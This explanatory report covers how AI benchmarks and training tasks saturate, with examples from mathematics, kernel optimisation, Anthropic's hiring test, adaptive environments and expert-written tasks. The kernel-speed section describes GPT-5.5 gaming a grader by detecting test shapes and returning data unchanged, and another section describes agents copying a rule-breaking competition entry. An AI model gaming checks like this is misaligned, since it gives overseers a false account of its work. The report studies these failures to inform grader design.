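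First Proof (2026), a mathematics project, shows both the value and the limits of new items. It tests AI systems on ten new research problems each time. In October 2026 the best system solved nine, GPT-6 Astra working alone solved seven, and a system built on an openly available model solved none. The top two had each solved two fewer in the previous batch, so new batches of similar difficulty may not distinguish them for long. With only ten problems, the gap between nine and seven could already be due to chance. Expert reviewers also grade the writing and citations, which provides more information about each solution. For example, only four of Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately.

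### Does expert curation help?

Akhtar and colleagues say in their abstract that expert curation affects how well a benchmark resists saturation. This would be important to anyone paying specialists to write tasks, but the paper's evidence is weaker than the abstract suggests.

In the raw comparison, benchmarks written by crowdworkers (people paid per item, usually without special training) are saturated more often than expert-curated ones. But they are also older, and the age difference between the types of curation is statistically significant (p = 0.0017). The researchers report less saturation among expert-curated benchmarks of comparable age, but warn that age may still distort the comparison. The regression was the best opportunity to separate the influence of age from that of curation, and it identified age and size as the predictors. Benchmarks written entirely by models or programs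 also showed little saturation, probably because they are recent too.

Expert curation doesn't guarantee that a benchmark will take long to saturate. The paper labels both of its fully detailed examples, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond (a set of graduate-level science questions), as the work of experts. MATH-500 has one of the highest indices in the study. The top scores listed for GPQA Diamond, 87.7% and 82.9%, give an index of about 0.80.

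Akhtar and colleagues also name two expert-curated benchmarks that remained unsaturated despite long exposure, ARC-AGI (a series of abstract puzzles) and BIG-Bench Hard. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement has since reported a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later and harder version of ARC-AGI. According to EconoTimes (2026), the foundation that runs the benchmark recorded that score with one harness, the software that presents the puzzles and passes on the model's moves, but only 62.7% with its own standard harness. How close ARC-AGI-3 is to saturation therefore depends on the harness.

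The low index for BIG-Bench Hard may be out of date. Akhtar and colleagues caution that many leaderboards leave out newly released models. If a leaderboard includes only one or two strong recent models, the gap between first and fifth place stays wide, and the benchmark looks unsaturated even if current models can solve it.

Bowman and Dahl argued against having experts write the items of a broad benchmark. They worried that researchers who write their own tests tend to concentrate on the difficulties their field already studies. That applies less to a customs broker writing tariff questions than to a linguist testing language models, but a broker might still fill a test with famous disputes and leave out the routine shipments that make up most of the work.

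### How quickly hard benchmarks fall

FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians, is a recent example of how fast scores can rise. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives a best score of 2.0% at the outset, 24% after OpenAI's o3 model, and 40.7% at the end of 2025. Forecasters' median prediction for the end of 2025 was 40%.

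The best score had reached 94% by September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). In August 2025 Todd, who was more optimistic than most forecasters, had predicted 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030.

FrontierMath's hardest section, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on it. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that by 12 September AI models had solved every Tier 4 problem at least once and Epoch AI had declared the section saturated. A successor, FrontierMath Erdős, contains 68 open problems.

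Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions from many fields, was one of the least saturated benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues examined closely. Its index was 0.22, and the first and fifth models were 11.4 points apart. Based on these figures, the best model probably scored about 38% and the fifth about 26%. The best score on FrontierMath was similar at the end of 2025 and more than doubled over the next nine months. The low index for Humanity's Last Exam therefore shows that it distinguished between the models of that time, but is little guide to how well it distinguishes between those of late 2026.

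Mathematics benchmarks may saturate unusually fast. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected scores for several thousand openly available models on six benchmarks. For each benchmark, they estimated the best score developers could realistically reach with a given amount of computing power for the first stage of training, next-word prediction. The estimates fit newer models well on four benchmarks. On the hardest level of MATH, however, newer models kept exceeding them, so developers were getting better results from the same computing power.

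The same study found that models with only the first stage of training scored close to the best fully trained models on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge-heavy exam, but far below them on hard mathematics. Later training, which includes reinforcement learning, evidently improves mathematics much more than recall of facts. A benchmark of specialist facts might therefore take longer to saturate than a mathematics benchmark that starts at the same score, but this is an inference, and the study covers multiple-choice exams rather than professional work.

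Outside mathematics, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities models need for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Their report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, is from the independent evaluator METR.

### Should a benchmark start near zero?

The obvious way to delay saturation is to make a benchmark extremely hard from the start. Ofir Press, who co-created SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, is well known for advocating this. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) summarises the advice as follows. A benchmark is already obsolete if the top model scores 80% on the day of release, and designers should aim for a score between 0.1% and 10%. Press also proposes a "−200%" rule, which says that questions should be so hard that models could become three times better and still score zero.

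FrontierMath followed the first part of this advice by starting at 2%, but scores still reached 94% in less than two years. Todd has since concluded that a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. If so, starting at 1% instead of 8% adds only three doublings, and the rise from 2% to 24% that came with o3 was more than three.

A very low starting score also has drawbacks. On FrontierMath Erdős, four of the five models scored zero, so the benchmark can't rank those four. The "−200%" rule would put every model in that position, at least for a while. Such a benchmark is also nearly useless for training until models begin to solve some of it. A mix of difficulties avoids both problems, because the easier items separate today's models and the harder ones leave room to measure later progress.

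The researcher Shashwat Goel (shash42) raised a different objection in *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, a 2026 response to Press. A low score at launch may come from how the designer selected the items. A common method is to collect candidate items, run a strong model on them and keep only those it gets wrong.

Suppose a designer tests a model on 1,000 candidate items and it solves 700. The designer publishes the other 300, on which the model scores 0% by construction. A second model that also solves 70% of the candidates, but makes its mistakes independently of the first, would solve 70% of the published items. The top score would rise from 0% to 70% even though the second model is no better than the first.

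Goel admits that real models' errors are not independent, and that the discarded items may in fact be easier. A less extreme case still produces a large jump in score. Suppose neither model can solve 150 of the 1,000 items, and each has an 82% chance of solving any of the other 850. The first model again fails about 300 items, 150 that it can't solve and about 150 on which it was unlucky. The second model solves 82% of the items on which the first was unlucky, so it scores about 41% on the published benchmark. Testing the first model several times and keeping only the items it never solves would remove much of the luck, but the benchmark would still include items that fall in that model's blind spots, which another model may not share.

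Bowman and Dahl made a similar argument in 2021, when several research groups were building benchmarks from items that fooled a reference model. They wrote that collecting such items is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. A new model can top the leaderboard by making different mistakes from the reference model, even if it makes no fewer. A developer could do this deliberately by avoiding the reference model's training data. The method also discards items that test what the reference model already does well, so a later model could lose those skills without its score dropping.

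SuperGLUE had a similar history. Its organisers asked other researchers for tasks in 2019 but had to leave most of them out because the model BERT already matched or beat ordinary human annotators on them. They kept eight tasks on which BERT did poorly. By early 2021, Bowman and Dahl considered all eight effectively saturated. Fast general progress explains part of this, but the example shows that choosing tasks the current best model does poorly on does little to keep a benchmark difficult for the next one.

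These objections don't apply to filtering tasks for training, as Bae and colleagues did. The aim there is to find tasks from which one particular model can still learn, and nobody treats its score on them as a measure of general ability. The problem arises when someone reuses the filtered set to compare different models.

Goel wants designers to minimise the score that models reach after people have tried hard to raise it. Designers can ask what a model would have learned if someone trained it on similar items until it scored 90%, and what it still couldn't do. Often the model could reach that score through a shortcut. In some multiple-choice tests, the wrong options resemble each other, so a model can pick out the right one without seeing the question. Goel reports that at least half the questions in MMMU Pro, which is meant to test understanding of images, can be answered correctly without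 the image.

Designers can look for shortcuts before release by training a small model on the data and reading its answers, by asking a coding agent to find exploits, or by asking specialists whether there is an easier way to score well. This takes more work than filtering, but it addresses a cause of early saturation that filtering can miss. Press also recommended removing shortcuts, so the disagreement is mainly about priorities. Goel's order seems better, especially for a benchmark that might later supply training tasks, because reinforcement learning is a persistent search for ways to raise the score.

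### When saturation is good news

If a benchmark properly tests a well-defined skill and the best models all score near its true ceiling, they have probably mastered the skill. Akhtar and colleagues regard this kind of saturation as real progress. Saturation is a problem when scores converge because the test is too small, too shallow or too easy to exploit, and the models still differ in ways that matter to users.

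Giving models new work of the same kind can show whether a high benchmark score reflects real ability. Bowman and Dahl noted that the top systems on language-understanding leaderboards could fail badly on simple cases of the skills those leaderboards were meant to test. FrontierMath scores have been a much better guide to performance on new problems. In the same months that those scores approached the ceiling, AI disproved the unit distance conjecture and found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, neither of which had a known answer to memorise. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new mathematics.

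Professional work rarely offers such a public confirmation. If several agents matched the 95% that experienced people scored on the customs benchmark HSCodeComp, each would still disagree with the answer key on about 32 products. Customs specialists would have to examine those products to find out whether the agents or the key was wrong.

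## Which kinds of task stay informative as models improve?

A model that always passes a task with a pass-or-fail score learns nothing more from it. Designers have four main ways to delay this. They can score solutions by quality, generate harder tasks as the model improves, set the model against opponents, or use problems that nobody has solved. Any of these can stop giving a useful signal while the task still looks open-ended.

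### Scores with room above a pass

In an optimisation task, the model has to find the best solution it can, not just a correct one. A common example is writing a fast kernel, a small program that runs one operation, such as matrix multiplication, on a graphics processor. The grader checks that the model's kernel gives the same output as a reference version, then times both. A kernel that takes half as long as the reference scores 2. Even when every attempt in a group is correct, the scores can differ.

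*LLM4LLM* (2026) compares systems on the second level of KernelBench, a benchmark for writing kernels. QiMeng-Kernel and STARK wrote correct kernels for 99% and 100% of the tasks, so a test of correctness would hardly distinguish them. Their average speed-ups over the standard PyTorch library were 1.22 times and 2.69 times. This gap is large, though the comparison is rough because STARK ran on a version of the chip with less memory and the two systems write in different programming languages.

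Whether a task stays informative depends largely on where the designer sets the pass mark. QiMeng-Kernel passed 99% of the tasks if a correct kernel was enough, 66% if the kernel also had to beat PyTorch, and 8% if it had to be twice as fast as PyTorch. When models pass nearly all of a set of kernel tasks, a developer can therefore make the set informative again by raising the pass mark instead of writing new tasks.

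*Dr. Kernel* (2026) describes training a model with 14 billion weights to write kernels. With extra rounds of revision at test time, the model produced kernels at least 1.2 times as fast as the reference on 31.6% of the second-level tasks, compared with 28.6% for GPT-5 and 26.7% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. One obstacle was "lazy optimization", where the model makes easy improvements but leaves the main bottleneck in place. The remedy was to reward the model for removing bottlenecks found by a profiler, a tool that measures where a program spends its time.

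Speed scores also reward cheating unusually heavily. *JustGoal* (2026) describes a case in which GPT-5.5 had to speed up ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The model's kernel detected the shapes of the test data and returned the data unchanged, for an apparent speed-up of 374 times. That kernel might appear in a group of eight with one honest kernel that doubles the speed and six that gain nothing. GRPO would then give the cheating kernel an advantage of +2.65, the honest one −0.37 and the others −0.38, so training would discourage real progress almost as strongly as no progress.

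When the grader is sound, a continuous score can separate many models at once. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports on 153 runs in which 18 models tried to train a small language model to a set standard in as few steps as possible. The starting recipe needs 3,290 steps and the human record is 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726, Opus 5 reached 2,920 and GPT-5.5 only 3,234. But these are the best results from runs of very different lengths. After 24 hours Fable 5 had reached 3,010 and Opus 5 had reached 3,045, so Fable 5 gained most of its lead in the following days.

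Some open problems in mathematics have the same form. One is to fit 26 circles inside a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) describes training a model on a single problem of this kind, with the sum of the radii as the reward and zero for an invalid arrangement. On another problem, which asks for the tightest upper bound on a certain constant, the method set a record of 1.50286. The aim was to find one record solution rather than to make a better general model. Changing the weights may not be necessary for this, since *EurekAgent* (2026) reports better results than earlier systems of this type on circle packing and two other problems, from an agent that received no training on them.

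The circle problem also leaves little room for improvement. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) gives the best known sum as 2.634 in 2012, 2.63586 after Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve and 2.63598 after a later system. The last improvement is about 0.005%. To allow for rounding, some graders accept overlaps of up to a millionth between circles. This can add up to 0.000026 to the sum, about a fifth of the last improvement, so two systems could swap places on a leaderboard because their graders allow different amounts of overlap.

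### Anthropic's performance-engineering test

Tristan Hume, a lead on the Anthropic team that makes software run faster on AI chips, described in January 2026 how the company's own models kept beating its hiring test. His account, *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, is unusually detailed about why each version of the test lasted or failed.

The first version gave applicants four hours to speed up a program on a simulated chip, and they could use AI. The simulator counts the clock cycles (the chip's basic steps) that the program takes, and fewer is better. Hume wanted a problem that resembled the job, offered many separate ways to improve the program, and was too deep for anyone to exhaust in the time. About 1,000 people took the test over a year and a half, and it helped Anthropic hire most of the team.

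By May 2025, more than half the applicants would have done better by handing the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost all of them within the four-hour limit. Hume started the second version at the point where Opus 4 had begun to struggle, added features to the simulated chip, removed a part that Claude had already solved, and cut the time to two hours.

The second version lasted several months, until Claude Opus 4.5 reached the pass mark in under an hour. After two hours it had matched the best human score, which came from someone who had relied heavily on Claude 4. Hume rejected a ban on AI, partly because it would be hard to enforce and partly because engineers use AI in the job. Asking applicants to beat Claude by a wide margin also seemed unworkable, because people spend about half the two hours understanding the problem and would always be behind the model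 they were supposed to be steering.

Hume then tried another realistic problem, based on difficult work at Anthropic. The program had to turn the rows of a table into columns without sending too many requests to the same section of memory at once. Opus 4.5 avoided the difficulty by reorganising the whole computation so that the data could stay as they were. Hume changed the problem to rule out that approach, and the model seemed to be stuck, but with more time to think it found the efficient solution. Engineers have struggled with such memory conflicts on many kinds of chip, which made the problem realistic but, Hume suspects, also gave the model plenty of relevant training data.

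Hume therefore gave up realism in the third version. He modeled it on puzzle games by Zachtronics, in which players program imaginary machines with very few instructions (in one game, about ten per chip). Applicants solve several such puzzles in as few instructions as possible and must build their own debugging tools. Opus 4.5 failed the first medium-hard puzzle, and Hume's colleagues confirmed that people other than Hume could still beat the model on the full set. Early scores also matched the quality of applicants' previous work. These signs are encouraging, but they apply only to the models available at the time.

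Anthropic released the original problem to the public, using the second version's simulated chip. Hume's account gives these scores:

| Cycles | Model | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 2,164 | Claude Opus 4 | Many hours in Anthropic's test harness |
| 1,790 | Claude Opus 4.5 | An ordinary session, about equal to the best human score in two hours |
| 1,579 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Two hours in the harness |
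| 1,548 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Many more than two hours in the harness |
| 1,487 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.5 hours in the harness |
| 1,363 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Many hours in an improved harness |

The kernel optimization test no longer worked for hiring, but it still distinguished stronger models from weaker ones, and people with unlimited time still outperformed them. *Beating Claude at the Kernel Optimization Challenge* describes a solution that reached 1,158 cycles in February 2026 and ranked only 32nd on a public leaderboard.

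The scores have continued to fall. The investment firm Paradigm now hosts a leaderboard, and its guide, *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge*, lists 1,378 cycles for Opus 4.8 after three hours and 999 for Fable 5 after four. Paradigm warns that these are single runs that others may not be able to repeat.

The score may not be able to fall much further. *Anthropics Compiler Challenge*, a programmer's analysis of the problem, describes having to keep several parts of the chip busy in each of about 1,000 cycles. The chip can do only a limited amount of work per cycle, so there is a minimum score, even if nobody has proved what it is.

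### Do unfamiliar puzzles still hold?

Anthropic does not appear to have published results for newer models on the third version, so the evidence must come from similar tasks. *ISA-Bench* (Pola, Majumdar and Balasubramanian, 2026) tested 14 models on 92 tasks from five programming games. One was TIS-100, a Zachtronics game in which the player programs a grid of small processors that pass numbers to each other. No model solved more than three of the seven TIS-100 tasks, even with five tries and feedback after each failure. But these were openly available models with 8 to 32 billion weights, much weaker than the models Hume had to worry about.

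Two studies of deliberately awkward programming languages are more informative because they include stronger models. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) asks models to solve 80 short exercises in languages such as Brainfuck, which has only eight commands. Top models solve the same exercises perfectly in Python. Five strong models scored between 0% and about 11%, depending on the language, and worked examples barely helped. GPT-5.4 never solved more than about 6% of the exercises in Brainfuck.

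In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) then gave models a workspace where they could keep files, run code as often as they liked and build tools. On the same exercises, GPT-5.4 solved 79 of 80 in Brainfuck and averaged 99.7% across four languages, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9%. Both models mostly wrote Python programs that generated Brainfuck instead of writing it directly. When the researchers forbade this, GPT-5.4's Brainfuck score fell from 79 to 29 and Opus 4.6's from 64 to 27.

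An unfamiliar language is therefore a much weaker obstacle once a model can translate the problem into a familiar one. This approach may work poorly on Hume's puzzles, because they reward short programs and generated code can be very long. In one exercise, Opus 4.6 replaced a failed handwritten program of 1,884 bytes with a working generated one of 24,500 bytes. But a model could also write a program that searches for short solutions, and such a search might work well because so few instructions are available.

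*claude opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game* describes a similar case, a hobbyist's private puzzle game that AI agents failed to complete for four months in 2026, until Claude Opus 5 completed it in August. The hobbyist had been improving the agent's tools throughout and had changed them again the night before, so the success may not be due entirely to the new model. Overall, Hume's puzzles are probably easier for the best models of December 2026 than they were for Opus 4.5.

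A test can also lose its purpose without becoming easy. In *Hunger beats tenure*, Rieseberg (2026) explains why another Anthropic team stopped giving coding interviews in October. Claude had become better at small coding challenges, and the team's most effective engineers were succeeding regardless of how well they did on those challenges.

### When an open-ended score goes flat

For training, it matters more whether a model's attempts differ than how far its score is from the best possible. When Opus 4.5 first worked on Hume's second version, it made all the common improvements and then stopped at what most people also take to be the limit set by memory speed. After Hume told it an achievable cycle count, it found a way around the memory bottleneck.

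Such a stopping point is called a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves. If all the attempts in a group end there with the same count, every advantage is zero, just as it would be if they had all solved the task perfectly. A target score can help, as it did here, but someone has to know the target is reachable.

*Solving Anthropic's Original Performance Take-Home with OpenEvolve* records a similar plateau on the released problem. The program OpenEvolve repeatedly prompted Gemini 3 Pro to modify earlier solutions and kept the good ones. In 15 rounds, which took about half an hour and cost $3, the cycle count fell from roughly 148,000 to 2,160. Another 30 rounds over two hours barely lowered it. Others have since got below half that figure, so the search stalled well short of the best possible solution.

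Attempts that differ slightly cause another problem. Because GRPO divides by the spread of a group's scores, the two invented groups below have the same advantages, counting fewer cycles as better:

| Cycles in three attempts | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,487, 1,490, 1,493 | 1,490 | 2.4 | +1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| 1,400, 1,490, 1,580 | 1,490 | 73.5 | +1.22, 0, −1.22 |

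The best attempt in the first group is 0.2% better than the middle one, and in the second group it is 6% better. GRPO gives both the same weight. In a simulator that counts cycles exactly, the 0.2% difference is real. On a physical chip, running times vary slightly between runs, so a difference that small may be chance. The model would then learn to imitate whatever the luckiest attempt contained. This risk grows as the model improves, because real differences between good solutions shrink while the measurement noise stays the same.

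Developers can reduce the noise by timing each solution repeatedly and averaging the results. If the errors are independent, the average of nine timings varies a third as much as a single timing. Developers can also round scores to the precision of the measurement. Rounding to the nearest ten turns all three counts in the first group into 1,490, so they produce no update, and leaves the second group unaffected. Leaving out the division would preserve the difference in size, but a task scored in thousands of cycles would then outweigh one scored in single digits unless developers rescaled the scores by hand.

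### Tasks that get harder with the model

A program can also produce new tasks at a difficulty that suits the model's current ability. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) presents 400 environments that work this way. Each has a program that generates problems at a chosen level of difficulty and another that checks the answers. In the sorting environment, for example, a higher level means a longer list of numbers.

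The model starts at level 0 in every environment. The software opens the next level once the model has made enough attempts at the highest open level and got at least 90% of them right. Each environment draws problems at random from its own range of recent levels. The lower end of that range also moves up, so the model doesn't spend time on problems it mastered long ago.

The checking program's task is easier than the model's. It can run code even when the model can't, and it often doesn't have to solve the problem. For a calculus exercise, the generator can choose a function, differentiate it and give the model the derivative to integrate. Solving a hard Sudoku takes long reasoning, but checking a completed grid only requires applying the rules.

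Zeng and colleagues first compared rising difficulty with fixed ranges in two environments, sorting and multiplication. With a fixed range of easy levels, the share of informative problems, those on which the model's attempts scored differently, eventually fell to zero, and learning stopped. With a very wide range, some problems stayed informative, but most were too easy or too hard. Rising difficulty kept the share of informative problems highest and gave better results on 50 environments left out of training.

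The advantage held when they trained four models on 256 environments at once. After 400 steps, the highest open level ranged from 0 in some environments to 12 in others, so no single setting would have suited them all. However, the fixed range used for comparison was 0 to 20. At least eight of its 21 levels were above anything the model had reached in any environment, which made it a fairly weak baseline. A range chosen separately for each environment would have been a harder test, although the method removes the need to find those ranges in advance.

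The main experiment used a model with 1.5 billion weights that other researchers had already trained for more than 20,000 GPU-hours, until it had nearly stopped improving. Training it for about 1,100 more GPU-hours on the 400 environments raised its average on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 points, while 3,600 more on the original tasks raised it by 0.49 points. The new environments therefore helped, but it is unclear how much of the gain came from rising difficulty, because the tasks were also new to the model. In a separate test on a model with no previous reinforcement learning, training on the environments beat training on a collection of 103,000 mathematics problems by about 2 points. The collection had cost roughly $138,000 to build.

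Variety seems to matter as much as difficulty. A single sorting environment can generate endless problems, but they all require much the same skill. Zeng and colleagues trained the same four models on 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, and each increase improved results on environments not used in training.

The customs example has the same limitation. A program could make the shipment harder by adding products. If an agent codes each product correctly 90% of the time, independently, it gets all 12 products right 28% of the time, but all 24 products in a larger shipment right only 8% of the time. The pass rate falls, even though the larger shipment involves no tariff rule that the smaller one couldn't have involved. Making the individual products harder to code would require someone who knows which distinctions cause trouble.

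The method also needs a starting level that the model can pass, because raising the difficulty doesn't help a model that is stuck at level 0. Zeng and colleagues used only tasks that a program can check. They regard writing and open-ended research as unsolved cases, because it is unclear what a difficulty setting would control in them. They also tried having strong models build the environments, but found it hard to maintain quality without people.

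### Opponents and changing worlds

In self-play, a model competes against a copy of itself. Because the two players are equal, each wins half the games if there are no draws. The model's pass rate p therefore stays at 50%, where p(1 − p) is highest, however strong the model becomes. The best-known result comes from the board game Go. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which had learned only from games against itself, won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

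A model that plays against a copy of itself wins about half its games whether or not it is still learning, so developers need outside opponents to measure improvement. Self-play can also leave weaknesses that no copy ever exploits. For example, researchers trained an opponent that beat KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human, in more than 97% of games, although the opponent was poor at ordinary Go.

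Unlike Go, most professional work has no rules that decide a winner, so a contest between two legal memos is only as reliable as the judge comparing them.

Contests among many agents can also narrow the range of solutions they try. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reviews a public machine-learning competition in which many entrants used AI agents. Many entries were small changes to the leading ones, which spread good ideas quickly. But when an entry scored unusually well by breaking the rules, other agents sometimes copied it and built on it. Continued improvement on a leaderboard may therefore come from many versions of one idea, and that idea may be invalid.

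Some companies sell environments based on a changing world. *Environments for intelligence that adapts*, a startup's page for E.env, advertises trading tasks generated from real market data as "non-saturating". It argues that successful trading makes a market more efficient, so old strategies stop working and the agent has to find new ones, but it presents no measurements to support this.

The argument applies best to live markets. In a recording of past prices, an agent's trades don't change what happens next unless the builder simulates the other traders' reactions. With enough practice, an agent could memorize the recording.

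Market scores may also remain spread out without being informative. Suppose a strategy's average yearly profit equals the standard deviation of its yearly profit, which would be a respectable record. If returns are independent and normally distributed, that strategy makes money only about 54% of the time over 96 hours, the horizon in E.env's illustration, compared with 50% for a strategy with no skill. Scores would differ widely between attempts, but nearly all of the variation would be luck, so GRPO would need a great many attempts to detect the skill.

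### Unsolved problems with checkable answers

Unsolved problems have no known answer to leak, and they can serve as tasks if a proposed solution is much easier to check than to find. For example, a verified counterexample disproves a conjecture, and a computer can check a proof written in a formal language.

Matt von Hippel, a science writer and former physicist, set a challenge of this kind for AI companies in 2026. The task was the very long calculation of a nine-loop amplitude in a theoretical model of particle physics. *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026) explains that he chose a huge calculation because its difficulty seemed easier to judge in advance than that of finding a new idea, which becomes clear only after someone has found it. Claude completed the calculation about a month later.

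Famous open problems have not proved much more resistant to AI. Besides the unit distance and Jacobian results, AI had by early September 2026 solved one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. Decades of failed human attempts are therefore a poor guide to how long a problem will remain unsolved by AI.

Most unsolved problems still make poor training tasks, because a model will usually fail every attempt, as most models tested on FrontierMath Erdős did. For tasks like this, practitioners rely on a person having solved the problem independently, but no one has solved these. A conjecture may also be false, and then a grader that accepts only proofs will reject every attempt. Accepting either a proof or a disproof avoids this problem, but the model still can't learn from the score until one of its attempts succeeds.

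After that first success, the problem soon loses its value, because its solution is likely to enter the text on which later models train, and the task then has a known answer. Such problems are also scarce. FrontierMath Erdős contains only 68, while DeepSeek used many thousands of coding tasks for one model.

Open optimisation problems avoid some of these difficulties because they reward partial progress. For example, any valid arrangement of 26 circles earns a score, so a model can start learning long before it sets a record. Most famous conjectures have no such measure of partial progress, so someone who knows the field would first have to find intermediate results that are easier to reach and worth proving.

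## What does a domain expert contribute to a task?

A domain expert can choose work that matters, supply rules that practitioners follow but rarely write down, foresee the mistakes a capable outsider would make, confirm that a task is possible, and define a good result. AI labs often hire these experts through data companies such as Mercor, Surge and Handshake. Kourabi and Patel report that the contracts are full time or part time and typically last at least three months. Some contractors also grade the model's answers and explain its errors.

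### Choosing the work

Economic statistics show which occupations are large, but not which parts of a job take up most of the week or lead to expensive mistakes. To build GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, OpenAI chose 44 occupations from sectors that each make up more than 5% of the US economy, and experienced practitioners helped write more than 1,000 tasks. According to Kourabi and Patel, these include filing a tax return for a fictitious person and making a commercial from stock footage.

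In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object to choosing fields by their share of the economy, arguing that the benefits of AI are very uneven and that many tasks don't justify the price of the best models. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks made with 14 specialised data companies, in fields such as chip design, biology and law. It deliberately leaves out government and real estate. Leaving fields out makes sense for comparing the strongest models, but less so for estimating how much of the economy AI could affect. Either way, someone still has to pick the tasks within each field.

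In the customs example, a broker might know that most shipments repeat earlier ones, and that the costly errors come from a few products whose descriptions omit the one property that determines the tariff code. Tasks drawn only from famous tariff disputes would never test whether an agent notices that a description is incomplete.

A domain expert's knowledge of how people work also affects what goes into the environment. One founder told Barber and Denain that coding environments are moving beyond a repository and its tests to include the issue tracker and other tools that engineers use every day.

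### Rules that stay inside a firm

Suppose the importer's invoice lists two products as "PLA-S" and "PLA-P". The importer's staff know that S means a spool of plastic filament and P means pellets, and that the two fall under different tariff headings. An agent could understand the tariff perfectly and still not know which product each code refers to.

In *Ignorance or Incompetence?*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how far an agent's success can depend on rules of this kind. They wrote or adapted 15 tasks, including reviewing contracts, auditing airline bookings and analysing mortgage escrow accounts. For each task, a person condensed the relevant conventions into a document of a few kilobytes. The researchers gave the agent the same instruction with or without this document. They referred only to an "established in-house specification" and told the agent to follow common practice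 if it found none, so that it would submit an answer either way.

One task is to work out what a product costs from the prices of its parts. The document sets a 12% overhead rate that applies again at every level of assembly, so a $100 part that passes through two levels costs $125.44. An agent that added the overhead only once would get $112, which is reasonable but wrong, and an agent without the document wouldn't have the rate. The document also requires the agent to count a missing price as 0 and to report −1 if a part's list of components leads back to the part itself.

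Tian and colleagues call a rule like this a convention gate. It is a private choice that nobody can work out from the instruction or the files, such as an internal threshold, a table of abbreviations, or one of several defensible definitions. An operator gate is a calculation that is hard to program correctly from scratch, and the document supplies working code for it. One example is betweenness centrality, which measures how often a person in a network lies on the shortest path between two others. A strong agent could in principle write that code itself, so an operator gate makes a task harder but not impossible.

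The researchers also ran a leak check, which scans the instruction and the environment for the hidden values and for any mention of the document. Nine of the 15 tasks have scripts for this check. The researchers concede that such a scan can miss a rule worded differently.

Claude Opus 4.8 attempted each task five times with the document and five times without it. It passed 51 of 75 attempts (68.0%) with the document and none without it. A second model, Qwen3.6-Plus, which ran in different agent software and always had the document, passed 17 of 75 attempts.

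| Task | Opus without document | Opus with document | Qwen with document | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts costing | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | Yes |
| Airline booking audit | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | Yes |
| Software dependency audit | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | Yes |
| Contract redline review | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | No |
| Clinical trial cohort | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | No |
| Inventory rollforward | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | No |
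| All 15 tasks | 0 of 75 | 51 of 75 | 17 of 75 | 7 kept |

For the last column, Tian and colleagues kept a task if Opus passed at least three of five attempts with the document and none without it, and Qwen passed at most two of five with it. Seven tasks met all three conditions.

These decisions are rough because each cell has only five attempts. If Opus could pass a task 20% of the time without the document, it would still fail all five attempts about a third of the time. The pooled result is much more reliable. If Opus's true pass rate without the document were 4% on every task, 75 failures in a row would happen only about 5% of the time.

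Three of the tasks provide no evidence about missing knowledge, because Opus failed every attempt even with the document. On the other 12, it passed 85% of the time with the document.

### What the document did and didn't change

To check whether the rules themselves had helped Opus, rather than just the longer prompt, the researchers gave it an altered document for the parts-costing task. The document was nearly identical in length and structure, but three rules were changed. The overhead rate, for example, went from 12% to 15%. Opus failed all five attempts, compared with five passes with the correct document. This is good evidence that the content of the rules mattered, though it comes from one task and one model.

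An expert's contribution to a task can fit on one page. For a task on indexing publications, Tian and colleagues cut the document from 4,379 bytes to 1,078 by removing explanations and worked examples, and Opus still passed every time. The shorter version contained an inclusion rule, an order of precedence, two tables of equivalent names and one convention for a calculation. Getting such a page from a working professional may be much harder, because the researchers could plant a private rule themselves, whereas a practitioner may follow a rule for years without stating it.

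A further test suggests that Qwen understood the documents despite its low score. For two small tasks, the researchers put the document and the data directly into a conversation, asked Qwen to restate the private rules, and then asked for the answer. It got both right in all 20 conversations, but it had failed all ten attempts at the same tasks when it had to find files, use tools and write its output in the required format. So a model can fail a task full of specialist rules for reasons unrelated to the specialism, and an expert who reads only the final score would misjudge what the model lacks.

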